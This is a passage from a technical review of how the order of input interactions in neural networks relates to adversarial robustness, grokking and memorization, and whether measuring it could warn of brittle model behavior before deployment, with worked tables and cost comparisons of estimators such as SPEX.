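Krotov and Hopfield also started from random noise and changed it until a network recognized a digit. The network with n = 2 was about 98.5% confident in images that looked like speckle. The high-power networks were about 10% confident in these images, the level of a random guess among ten digits.

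These results are limited to MNIST, and they don't show that a higher power makes every network robust. When Krotov and Hopfield used higher powers as activation functions in ordinary networks, the networks became more robust, but not as robust as dense associative memories, so other parts of the design must also matter.

A mathematical analysis suggests that the robustness comes from the prototypes. In *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting*, Thériault and Tantari studied a "student" network that tries to recover a hidden pattern from noisy examples produced by a "teacher" network. The attacker replaces a fraction of the student's starting pattern with values from one stored example. If the examples are close to the hidden pattern, as prototypes are, the attack is harmless because the student still ends up close to the hidden pattern.

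If each example contains only a faint trace of the hidden pattern, the attack can succeed. When the teacher has power 2 and the student has an even power p of at least 4, the largest fraction that the student tolerates is

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{a^{1/(p-1)}}{a^{1/(p-1)}+1}$$

where a grows in proportion to the number of examples. The formula agreed well with simulations for p = 4. It gives the following values.

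| a | p = 4 | p = 6 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 60% | 56% |

More examples always help, but a higher power p helps only when a is below 1. Holding a at the same value also takes many more examples as p rises. Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that their teacher has only one pattern, so the analysis doesn't fully describe attacks that make a network confuse two categories.

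Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, derived a guarantee that weakens as the power n rises if a network stores few patterns. Such a network is certain to recover a stored pattern if an attacker corrupts less than 1/(2n) of its units during each round of updates, which is 25% for n = 2 but only 1.7% for n = 30. These figures are guaranteed minimums, and a network may tolerate much more. When a network stores many patterns, a higher power can strengthen the guarantee. With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the guaranteed tolerance is 15% for n = 2 and 16.6% for n = 3.

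### Do the two bodies of evidence conflict?

Simplicity and low order can look like the same thing. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), for example, lists the finding that transformers learn low-order interactions first as a case of simplicity bias. If the two were the same, the experiments with shortcuts would directly contradict the idea that low order implies robustness.

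But the two kinds of research compare different things. Quanshi Zhang's group mostly compares interactions of different orders, often within the same network, and finds that high-order ones change more under attack. Shah and colleagues compare a network that uses one feature with a possible network that uses many. A network can be dangerously fragile if it depends entirely on one interaction, even if that interaction is relatively stable.

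Three rules for recognizing an object from ten cues show the difference. In the third column of the table, each cue has an independent 10% chance of disappearing. In the last column, an attacker chooses which cues to remove.

| Rule | Orders of its AND interactions | Chance that it still works | Cues an attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular cue must be present | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| All ten cues must be present | 10 | 35% | 1 |
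| At least six of the ten must be present | 6 to 10 | 99.8% | 5 |

The first two rules fit the claim that high-order interactions are fragile, at least under random damage. Both rules are equally vulnerable to an attacker who knows the rule. The third rule has only high-order interactions, but it is the most robust in both columns because it has more cues than it needs. A plain sum of the ten cues would have the same advantage with only order-1 interactions.

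Training a network toward low-order interactions may therefore prevent it from depending on unstable conditions that involve many variables, but it won't stop the network from relying on a single, easily changed cue. It could even encourage that reliance if the best alternative is a combination of several cues.

Researchers who study interaction order could reply that their claim about generalization concerns new data from the same source, so a shortcut that fails only when the setting changes is not a counterexample. That defense is fair for the stacked digits and photographs, but it doesn't cover the noisy linear feature, which lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, or the adversarial attacks. Deng and colleagues conceded in their 2021 paper that order does not fully determine robustness to attacks.

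A direct test would be to measure the AND and OR interactions of the networks trained on stacked digits and photographs. If these were mostly low-order and confined to the digit, they would show that a network can be very fragile with hardly any high-order interactions. Their location would reveal the problem only to someone who already knew that the network should not rely on the digit.

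## Does grokking fit the link between high order and memorization?

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. The network seems to switch from a memorized solution to a general rule, so if memorization is high-order, high-order interactions should fade at the jump. The two most closely studied tasks don't clearly show this. In modular addition, the memorized solution and the general rule have the same order. In sparse parity, the general rule uses fewer input variables but may have a higher order than the solution it replaces. Some networks also become more robust to adversarial attacks late in training, when studies of interaction order suggest they should become more fragile.

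### Generalization after a million steps

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the first experiments. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one run, the network saw half of all divisions modulo 97 and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect on it only after close to a million.

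Training on less data lengthened the delay before the network generalized. For a table of permutations, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other training methods. For one complicated formula, the network did not generalize within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

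Grokking isn't limited to arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

### Competing solutions

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, like moving a clock hand first by a and then by b. It does this at five frequencies. Its score for a possible answer c is approximately

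$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big)$$

where k runs over the five frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each. All five cosines reach their maximum when c is the correct answer, and they partly cancel for other values of c. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the others slightly improved its performance.

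The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built this algorithm while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized part.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network. Both fit the training data, but the generalizing circuit produces equally strong scores with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the weights needed for the general rule stay the same size however many examples there are. With few enough examples, memorization therefore needs smaller weights than the general rule. This implies that a network that has already grokked should return to memorizing if training continues on a much smaller dataset. In the paper's experiments it did,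 and test accuracy often fell to nearly 0%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts this "ungrokking" among the account's confirmed predictions.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes another case of grokking without it. The two solutions may not be fully separate. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the overfitting network already uses a distorted version of the general algorithm. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes the entire delay in its experiment to the sequence of training examples, but doesn't propose that this explains every case of grokking.

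Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe grokking as a race between memorization and generalization. They measured how long models of different sizes took to memorize random labels and how long they took to learn modular division. Small models learned division faster than they memorized labels and generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Larger models memorized much faster, and delayed generalization appeared at roughly the size where the two times were equal. From these trends, they predicted that no model size would grok consistently for prime moduli above about 168, and none of the sizes they tried did so at 197 or 199.

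Grokking still has no unified explanation, but in most of these accounts the solution the network uses changes. The question here is whether the order of the network's interactions changes too.

### Modular addition has order 2 throughout

If the two numbers, *a* and *b*, are the input variables, the highest possible order is 2. A memorized table needs that order, because knowing only *a* leaves every answer possible. The general algorithm needs it too, because each cosine in the formula expands into products of a term for *a* and a term for *b*.

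Masking would give the same result. The usual baseline is an average, and the sines and cosines of either number average to zero over all 113 possible values, so masking either one makes every product zero. In the idealized algorithm, neither number has an effect of its own, and the entire score comes from their interaction.

In a Fourier expansion suited to modular arithmetic, the general algorithm differs from memorization mainly in sparsity. A function of two numbers modulo 113 has 12,769 components: one constant, 224 that depend on a single number, and 12,544 that depend on both. A table of random answers spreads its variance evenly over all of them, so about 98% of its variation has order 2. For the general algorithm, the figure is 100%. Order thus barely differs between the two, and it is slightly higher for the general algorithm, the opposite of what the claim implies. But Nanda and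 colleagues found only 20 components of significant size in the trained network's scores, so the general solution is much sparser. This is consistent with the experiments by Gorji and colleagues, where favoring few parities worked better than favoring low degree.

Even this sparsity varies between networks that generalize. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the top five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's number embeddings, but only about 75% in two simpler networks that had also grokked.

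Splitting the numbers into smaller variables might not help. If the network received each number as seven binary digits, a memorized table would depend on all 14 variables. But the general rule would also need high-order interactions, because the leading digit of a sum depends on carries from all the digits below it.

Networks can also learn part of the rule before they grok. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found that a transformer learning modular addition did better than chance on new pairs before grokking. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs (a, b) whose reverse (b, a) was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer, and this intermediate solution also has order 2.

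### Sparse parity

Sparse parity has enough input variables for interaction order to change. Merrill and colleagues gave a network 40 random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had 1,000 training examples and had to learn which three bits mattered. The general solution has Fourier degree 3 and no AND interactions above order 3.

A memorized solution would involve some of the 37 irrelevant bits, so it may have a higher order, depending on how the network memorizes.

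| Way to classify all 1,000 training examples correctly | Highest Fourier degree | Input bits used | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the three relevant bits | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Weighted sum of single bits and pairs | 2 | 40 | about 50% |
| A separate detector for each training example | 40 | 40 | about 50% |

The middle row is possible because there are 821 parities of degree 2 or less. By a standard result, a linear classifier can fit about twice as many examples as it has terms, so these parities are almost certainly enough to match any labeling of 1,000 random examples. Networks also tend to learn low-degree parities first, so this kind of solution is at least as plausible as a set of detectors. If the network memorizes this way, its highest degree rises from 2 to 3 when it groks, while the number of bits it uses falls from 40 to 3.

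The claim about order therefore makes no clear prediction for sparse parity, but a claim about spread predicts that the irrelevant bits will lose their influence when the network generalizes.

Evidence from other kinds of model also points to spread. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression. If the model is linear in its inputs, all its interactions have order 1 before and after the jump, so a change in order can't explain the delay. They also induced grokking on algorithmic tasks by adding input dimensions containing spurious information.

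### What researchers have measured

Merrill and colleagues measured sparsity in neurons by counting, at each stage of training, how many of the 1,000 hidden neurons the network needed to keep all its predictions unchanged. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped, and ended at six or eight in each of five runs. Eight neurons are enough to detect each combination of the three relevant bits with a separate neuron, and Merrill and colleagues found a construction that needs only six. They speculate that the network learns something similar.

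The number of neurons is a poor guide to order, because one neuron can read all 40 bits, and a thousand neurons can jointly compute a function of only three bits. A general solution can also use many neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same algorithm for modular addition in circuits that range from concentrated to almost fully distributed. Its training method could redistribute the weights of a network that had already grokked without changing its test accuracy.

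*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) looks for progress before the jump and proves that the average gradient can already differ between relevant and irrelevant bits at the start of training. Suppose four bits out of 41 are relevant and a single ReLU neuron starts with equal weights on all 41. The gradient is then a degree-3 Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on/off state for a relevant bit's weight, and a degree-5 coefficient for an irrelevant bit's weight. By the paper's formula, the first is about 12 times as large. Training can therefore strengthen the relevant weights steadily while accuracy stays near 50%.

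This "Fourier gap" concerns the gradient, so it doesn't show which parities contribute to the network's output. Barak and colleagues note that almost all of a random network's sensitivity to its input comes from irrelevant bits. Once a network has perfectly learned the rule, it is no longer sensitive to those bits. Spread must therefore fall at some point during training, but these results don't show whether it falls at the jump.

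Most of their experiments also used new examples at every step, so the network had nothing to memorize. Accuracy still stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. A sudden improvement alone therefore does not show that a network has discarded a memorized solution. Only the runs with small, fixed training sets showed grokking, with a long gap between fitting the training data and generalizing.

### When the general rule has the highest order

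If every input bit is relevant, the correct parity has the highest possible degree. A network that generalized on this task would have to use an interaction among all its inputs, and no memorized solution could have a higher degree.

According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), transformers can in principle represent the parity of all their input bits, but it is very hard to train them to do so. They learn parities of a few bits much more easily. This is evidence that high-order rules are hard to learn, but a network that does learn full parity will be right on every new input.

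Wrong rules can also have a lower degree than the right one in less extreme cases. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, whose work on low-degree solutions came up earlier, give the example of a majority vote among three voters, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The correct function has degree 3. If the first two voters never both vote −1 in the training data, the function

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

fits every training example with only degree 2, so a network with the low-degree bias will tend to learn it instead. When the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes +1, its value is +1, although the majority voted −1.

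### Synergy among neurons

A different line of research measures interactions among a network's neurons during grokking. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used O-information, which is

$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\big]$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, Z is the joint state of n neurons or groups of neurons, and Z₋ⱼ is that state without group j. The value is positive when redundancy dominates, meaning the groups mostly share the same information, and negative when synergy dominates, meaning some information is available only from several groups together.

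Three copies of one random bit have an O-information of 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1. If two bits are random and a third indicates whether they differ, any two of the three determine the other, and the O-information is 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. For two variables, the O-information is always 0.

Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters. They used the lowest value as their measure of synergy and the highest as their measure of redundancy. They distinguished five phases with weak weight decay.

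| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | – |
| Emergence | rises | falls | loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | small peak in loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises quickly | rises quickly | – |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | accuracy improves |

With stronger weight decay, the third and fourth phases disappeared and the network generalized sooner. In both cases, synergy had risen and was falling again by the time test accuracy improved.

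Clauw and colleagues also found an early peak in synergy in networks that later grokked. With extremely strong weight decay, synergy was lower and the networks didn't grok. The early peak might help predict grokking, but such strong weight decay may simply have kept the networks from learning the task. Clauw and colleagues call for tests on more models.

These results don't show what happened to interactions among inputs. The network received only two numbers, so its input interactions couldn't exceed order 2, while the synergy measurements involved up to ten clusters. Suppose a single input has four equally likely values. Two neurons could encode the value as two bits, and a third could indicate whether those bits differ. Together they would have an O-information of −1, even though all three depend on one input. A single neuron can also respond to a combination of ten inputs without any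 synergy with other neurons.

Clauw and colleagues' entropy estimator is another limitation. Their Gaussian method describes the relationship between clusters using only correlations between pairs. In the three-bit example, every pair is uncorrelated, so such a method would give 0 instead of −1.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas proposed a more direct test of whether grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. They recommend partial information decomposition, which measures the two separately. O-information gives only their balance, so a drop in redundancy can look the same as a rise in synergy. They predict that redundancy will dominate while the network memorizes and that synergy will abruptly become dominant when it generalizes. They consider Clauw and colleagues' results partial support, although synergy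 in those results peaked before accuracy improved.

Riedl and Rosas's second prediction conflicts more directly with the link between high order and memorization. They predict that training methods that suppress higher-order dependencies should delay or prevent generalization but leave memorization intact. But if high-order interactions mainly store individual examples, suppressing them should make memorization harder. Sparse parity would be a good test, because knowing only one or two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer. Researchers would have to specify whether they are suppressing dependencies among inputs or among neurons. Riedl and Rosas warn that high-order behavior doesn't imply a high-order mechanism.

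### Delayed robustness

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported another late change, which they call delayed robustness. They tested networks against PGD attacks throughout long training runs. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist the attacks after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on normal ones. They found similar delays in networks trained on handwritten digits and other photographs, and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

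This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the research on interaction order. Quanshi Zhang's group found that networks add high-order interactions late in training and that attacks disturb high-order interactions more than low-order ones. If high-order interactions make a network vulnerable to attack, longer training should reduce its robustness.

Humayun and colleagues explain the improvement with a measure called local complexity. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Local complexity counts the neurons' boundaries that pass close to a data point. In most of their runs, it fell at first, rose while the network was fitting the training data, and then fell again. In the last phase, boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the border between categories, and the networks became robust.

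A network can have both low local complexity and high-order interactions. The ten-input cluster detector in the previous section only has interactions of orders 6 to 10. When all its inputs are 1, it turns off only if their sum falls by 5, so the nearest boundary is 5/√10 ≈ 1.6 away and the detector is linear within that distance. Late training could therefore add high-order interactions and still make a network more robust.

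Nor does low local complexity guarantee robustness. A purely linear network has no boundaries at all, but it can still be easy to attack.

The effect also depends on the architecture. Delayed robustness disappeared or came much later with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a layer's activations during training. Humayun and colleagues show that batch normalization pulls the boundaries toward the training data. When they trained a ResNet-18 with it on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. The "always" in the paper's title therefore doesn't hold for many standard image classifiers. Differences in architecture and training length may explain part of the apparent conflict with the research on interactions.

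Humayun and colleagues trained networks on randomly labeled digits, which the networks had to memorize. With more examples to memorize, local complexity rose for longer and fell later. This fits the idea that memorization makes a network more complicated near its training data, but local complexity doesn't measure how many input variables act together.

PGD can fail to fool a network that isn't robust, for instance if the network is so confident that it gives PGD almost no gradient to follow. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check. It reports delayed robustness under AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of several attacks, in a digit classifier and two language models. The perturbations were fairly small, and some of the networks were only modestly robust. In Pythia 160M, the larger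 language model, only 6.6% of predictions stayed the same under attack.

They trace the change to massive activations, a few values inside the network that become far larger than the rest and push its internal states away from the boundaries. When they set the four largest activations in the smaller language model to zero, local complexity rose from 11.7 to 43.1, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. But zeroing the four largest also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so some of the lost robustness may come from general damage to the network.

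### Interaction order during grokking

No published study appears to track AND and OR interactions through a grokking run. Existing studies measure frequencies, weights, neurons and boundaries, none of which can substitute for interaction order.

Sparse parity would make this experiment fairly easy. With 15 input bits there are only 32,768 possible inputs, so researchers could calculate the exact strength of every parity and every AND interaction at many points during training. They could track the total strength at each order and the share that involves irrelevant bits. If memorization is high-order, strength above order 3 should build up as the network fits the training data and disappear when it generalizes. If the network memorizes with single bits and pairs, strength should shift from orders 1 and 2 to order 3 as the irrelevant bits lose their influence.

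## Could interaction order warn of brittle behavior before deployment?

Developers could measure the order of a model's interactions before releasing it, and researchers have found several patterns that might serve as warning signs. But their papers don't test whether these patterns predict failures better than simpler checks, such as the model's confidence or a direct attack. Measuring interactions also takes about a thousand times as many model runs as an ordinary test.

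### The check step by step

1. Choose test inputs. The check reveals only interactions that these inputs set off, so they should resemble what the model will meet in use.
2. Choose about ten variables in each input, and their baseline values. In their 2026 study of language models, Lou and colleagues set aside words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, and picked ten of the others at random. The rest of the prompt stayed visible.
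3. Run the model on every masked version of each input.
4. Extract the salient AND and OR interactions, add up their strength at each order, and calculate how far positive and negative effects cancel.
5. Repeat this with a reference model, using the same inputs, variables and baseline values. Without a reference, nobody can say whether the results are unusual, because they depend heavily on these choices.

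Two numbers summarize the result for one input. The average order is the mean order of the interactions, weighted by their absolute effects. The uncancelled share is the absolute value of the sum of all effects, divided by the sum of their absolute values. The table shows two invented inputs to which a model gives the same score.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of order 1 | +3 | +3 |
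| Effects of order 2 | +1 | none |
| Effects of order 5 | none | +3 and −2 |
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Average order | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Uncancelled share | 100% | 50% |

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the model is 98% confident in both cases, but the check would mark only input B as suspicious.

Ten variables require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs per input, and twenty require 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Checking 1,000 inputs with ten variables each takes about a million runs, or two million with a reference model. Lou and colleagues also needed 30 to 60 seconds of processor time per prompt to fit the interactions, which adds 8 to 17 hours for 1,000 prompts processed one at a time.

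Ten variables cover little of a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 50 meaningful words and the model uses an interaction among five of them. If the check uses ten randomly chosen words, there is a 31% chance that it includes none of the five and misses the interaction. There is a 43% chance that it includes exactly one, in which case the interaction looks like an effect of order 1 because the other four words are always visible. A developer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model relies on simple patterns.

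### Estimators for longer inputs

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe a method that handles about 1,000 variables. It looks for a small number of large Fourier coefficients and assumes that the rest are close to zero. It works as follows:

1. A random rule selects 256 masked versions of the input. Their outputs give 256 totals, each the sum of a group of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one of them.
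2. The method then flips certain variables in all 256 versions, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped variables.
3. After several rounds of flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. Flipping one variable at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 variables. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair garbled messages, combines the flips so that about 50 rounds are enough.
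4. The method repeats the procedure with two more random rules and combines the results.

The code can reliably identify only sets up to a certain size. Kang and colleagues set this limit at five variables because most of the large coefficients they saw had a lower degree. They acknowledge that the method can fail if the function isn't sparse.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. It fits many small decision trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. The method uses a pattern the paper reports in language models, where if a set of variables has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. When one variable was removed from an important set, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time.

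| Method | Variables | Runs per input | Runs for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | – | 1 | 1,000 |
| All masked versions | 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| All masked versions | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 billion |
| SPEX | 100 | about 20,000 | about 20 million |
| ProxySPEX | 100 | about 2,000 | about 2 million |

Both methods are poorly suited to finding high-order interactions. If the estimated function has no Fourier coefficients above degree 5, it cannot have AND interactions above order 5, even if the network has them. The limit can be even lower for ProxySPEX, because Butler and colleagues let the procedure choose between trees with three levels, five levels or unlimited depth, and a sum of three-level trees contains no interactions among more than three variables.

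The evidence for the subset pattern has the same problem, because Butler and colleagues used SPEX to find the important sets. They also found that the trees did poorly on a simulated function made of ten parities of five variables each, with no related effects at lower degrees.

An AND interaction fits the subset pattern because its Fourier expansion includes every subset of its variables. But a high-order AND is hard to detect with random masks because its variables are rarely all visible at once. If each variable has a 50% chance of being visible, all the variables of an order-2 AND are visible in about 500 of 2,000 masked inputs, compared with about 63 for order 5 and about two for order 10.

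An estimator could miss a high-order interaction and still appear accurate, because both papers measure how well the estimate predicts outputs on random masked inputs. An AND of order 10 that adds 5 to the score of the full input accounts for only about a tenth as much of the variation in those outputs as a single word with an effect of 1. Masking fewer variables would help. If each variable had a 10% chance of being hidden, an AND of order 10 would stay complete in about a third of the masked inputs.

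These methods are more useful for explaining a known failure. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that an order-4 interaction among both instances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model toward this mistake. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. An order of 4 is low for a prompt of this length, and they had already found the mistake by asking the question.

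### High order and cancellation in confident answers

In their 2024 paper on the two phases of training, Zhang and colleagues argue that a confident answer may be unreliable if it depends on many high-order interactions or if positive and negative effects largely cancel, and that a low-confidence answer may be sound if it comes from a few simple interactions. They base this on the mislabeled images and the comparisons of training and test data described earlier. They don't test whether high-order interactions or strong cancellation on a new image predict a wrong answer.

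Cancellation is also closely related to confidence. Because the interaction effects add up to the output, the uncancelled share equals the difference in score between the full and the fully masked input, divided by the total strength of the interactions. An input with a low score therefore tends to have a low uncancelled share. To test whether cancellation provides information that confidence doesn't, researchers would have to compare inputs on which the model is equally confident.

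Zhang and colleagues calculate the score for the correct category, but nobody knows the correct category when a model is in use. If the model is wrong, that score is usually low, so strong cancellation may only reflect the error. A practical check would have to use the score for the model's own answer.

Some cancellation is normal. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured that about three-quarters of the interaction strength cancels in image classifiers that work well. A warning system would need a separate threshold for each kind of model.

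### A signal to stop training

He et al. propose that interactions could show when a network starts to overfit, and they call this "a principled approach for early stopping". They don't test this by stopping training when the signal appears and comparing the resulting networks with others.

The usual method is to stop training when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. Each check runs the network once per held-out example. The approach by He and colleagues requires training a second network on the test data, but anyone with enough labeled test data to do that could measure the loss on that data directly.

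Measuring order alone doesn't require a second network, but it still takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions on 200 Tiny-ImageNet images. With ten variables per image, measuring all 200 once takes 204,800 runs of the network, about 20 times as many as measuring the loss on all 10,000 validation images.

Interaction order might be worth the extra compute when there is too little data to hold any out. It might also show which training examples a network is starting to memorize, whereas held-out loss gives only an average. Identifying these examples is one of the aims of the 2024 paper. But the loss on each training example also gives a clue, since mislabeled examples usually have a high loss before the network memorizes them, and it takes less compute than interaction order.

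### Confusing samples

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, come closest to comparing interaction order with a signal that is easier to compute. They define "confusing samples" as inputs on which a network uses high-order interactions that largely cancel each other out. In practice, they identify these inputs by their average interaction order, because they rarely found strong high-order interactions without cancellation.

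The confusing samples overlapped considerably with the "hard" samples, the ones with the highest average loss during training, but the two groups weren't the same. Some hard samples had only a few interactions, so the network had found little evidence and was unsure. Some confusing samples had many simple interactions as well as high-order ones, and the network classified them confidently.

In these confident cases, order might add information that loss and confidence miss. But Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the network was more likely to fail on them, or on slightly altered versions of them. They also mislabeled 27 training images in each dataset to create clear examples of hard samples, which probably increased the overlap.

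Networks with similar accuracy had very different confusing samples. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied the early layers of trained networks into new ones and trained the remaining layers. For ResNet-56, they copied the first nine layers and compared the average order of each test image in pairs of networks.

| What differed between the two networks | Their confusing samples |
|---|---|
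| Early layers | Mostly different |
| Training data | Similar |
| Starting weights of the later layers | Similar |
| Architecture of the later layers | Similar |

Networks that shared only the first layer also had similar confusing samples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random differences between the networks' early layers determine which samples are confusing.

The experiments masked blocks of the early layers' output instead of parts of the image, which may explain part of this result. Two networks therefore had the same input variables for an image only when they had the same early layers. Masking the image itself would avoid this problem. The experiments also used adversarial training, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks.

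If the result holds, a developer can't use one list of high-order inputs for every model and has to check each new training run separately.

The result also raises doubts about order as a predictor of errors. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually expect different models to find the same examples hard. If two networks make many of the same mistakes but have unrelated confusing samples, order can't explain the mistakes they share. If they mostly make different mistakes, comparing their answers would reveal many of those mistakes with only two runs per input.

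### Interactions shared across language models

Lou and colleagues compared pairs of language models on the same prompts. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign. The models included several from the Qwen and Llama families, as well as older ones such as BERT-Large and Falcon-7B.

Depending on the model, each prompt produced an average of 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared interactions were stronger, had lower orders and mostly supported the predicted word, while the others largely canceled each other out.

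More advanced models had more in common. For each model in a pair, Lou and colleagues calculated

$$\kappa=\text{average}\;\frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}|+|v_{\text{other}}|}$$

where v_shared is the sum of the shared effects and v_other is the sum of the rest, and then averaged the two results. Pairs of advanced models scored between 61% and 77% on financial texts, even when they came from different families. Older or weaker models scored lower and relied more on interactions of their own. A low score might therefore be a sign that a model has learned patterns that other models don't support.

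The formula makes shared interactions look more dominant than they are, because it adds up effects before taking absolute values. Suppose a model has ten shared effects of +0.4, along with 40 other effects of +0.1 and 30 of −0.1. The shared effects sum to 4 and the others to 1, so κ is 80%, but the shared interactions account for only 36% of the total strength.

The choice of predicted word may also favor advanced models. Lou and colleagues picked a word that both models in a pair ranked highly. Two strong models often predict the same next word, so both have interactions that support it. A weak and a strong model may do so less often, and the chosen word may then be neither model's top prediction. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large are at a further disadvantage because they were trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than to continue a text.

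Part of the difference between models may come from the search for interactions. Chen and colleagues found with BERT that two searches on the same network can return very different lists. Running the search twice on one model would show how many interactions appear "unshared" because of the search alone.

The study used only 20 samples from each of its two text collections and didn't measure whether low κ predicts wrong answers. A high κ could also be falsely reassuring, because models can share interactions that lead to wrong answers. For example, two models that have learned the original trolley problem may share the interaction that makes them answer the harmless version incorrectly.

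### Cheaper signals

To be useful, interaction order would have to reveal failures that simpler checks miss. The next table compares their approximate costs.

| Signal | Runs per input | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 1 | How well the model does on average on similar data |
| Confidence | 1 | Which answers the model is unsure about |
| Agreement with a second model | 2 | Which answers depend on the choice of model |
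| PGD attack with 32 steps | about 100 | A small change that causes an error, if the attack succeeds |
| Interaction order, ten variables | 1,024 | Which answers depend on many variables together |

The figure for the attack counts each gradient calculation as two extra runs. A successful attack is also stronger evidence of brittleness than a high average order, because it produces an actual error. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust.

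None of the papers above compares how well interaction order and any of these signals predict failures on new inputs. The comparison between confusing and hard samples comes closest, but it measures overlap rather than success at predicting errors.

Another alternative that needs little compute is to hide a random tenth of the variables a few dozen times and record the average drop in the score. An AND interaction of order 10 loses about 65% of its effect, while an OR interaction of the same order loses almost nothing. This test separates fragile interactions from redundant ones, whereas average order treats both as equally complex.

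### An invented example

Suppose 50 of 1,000 test inputs are brittle, meaning that a small rewording changes the model's answer. Suppose also that a test based on interaction order detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not brittle | 95 | 855 | 950 |
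| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the flagged inputs are brittle, compared with 5% of all inputs. The flags would help a reviewer decide which inputs to check first, but about 70% of them would be false alarms, and the test would miss ten brittle inputs. If only five of the 1,000 inputs were brittle, the same test would catch four of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

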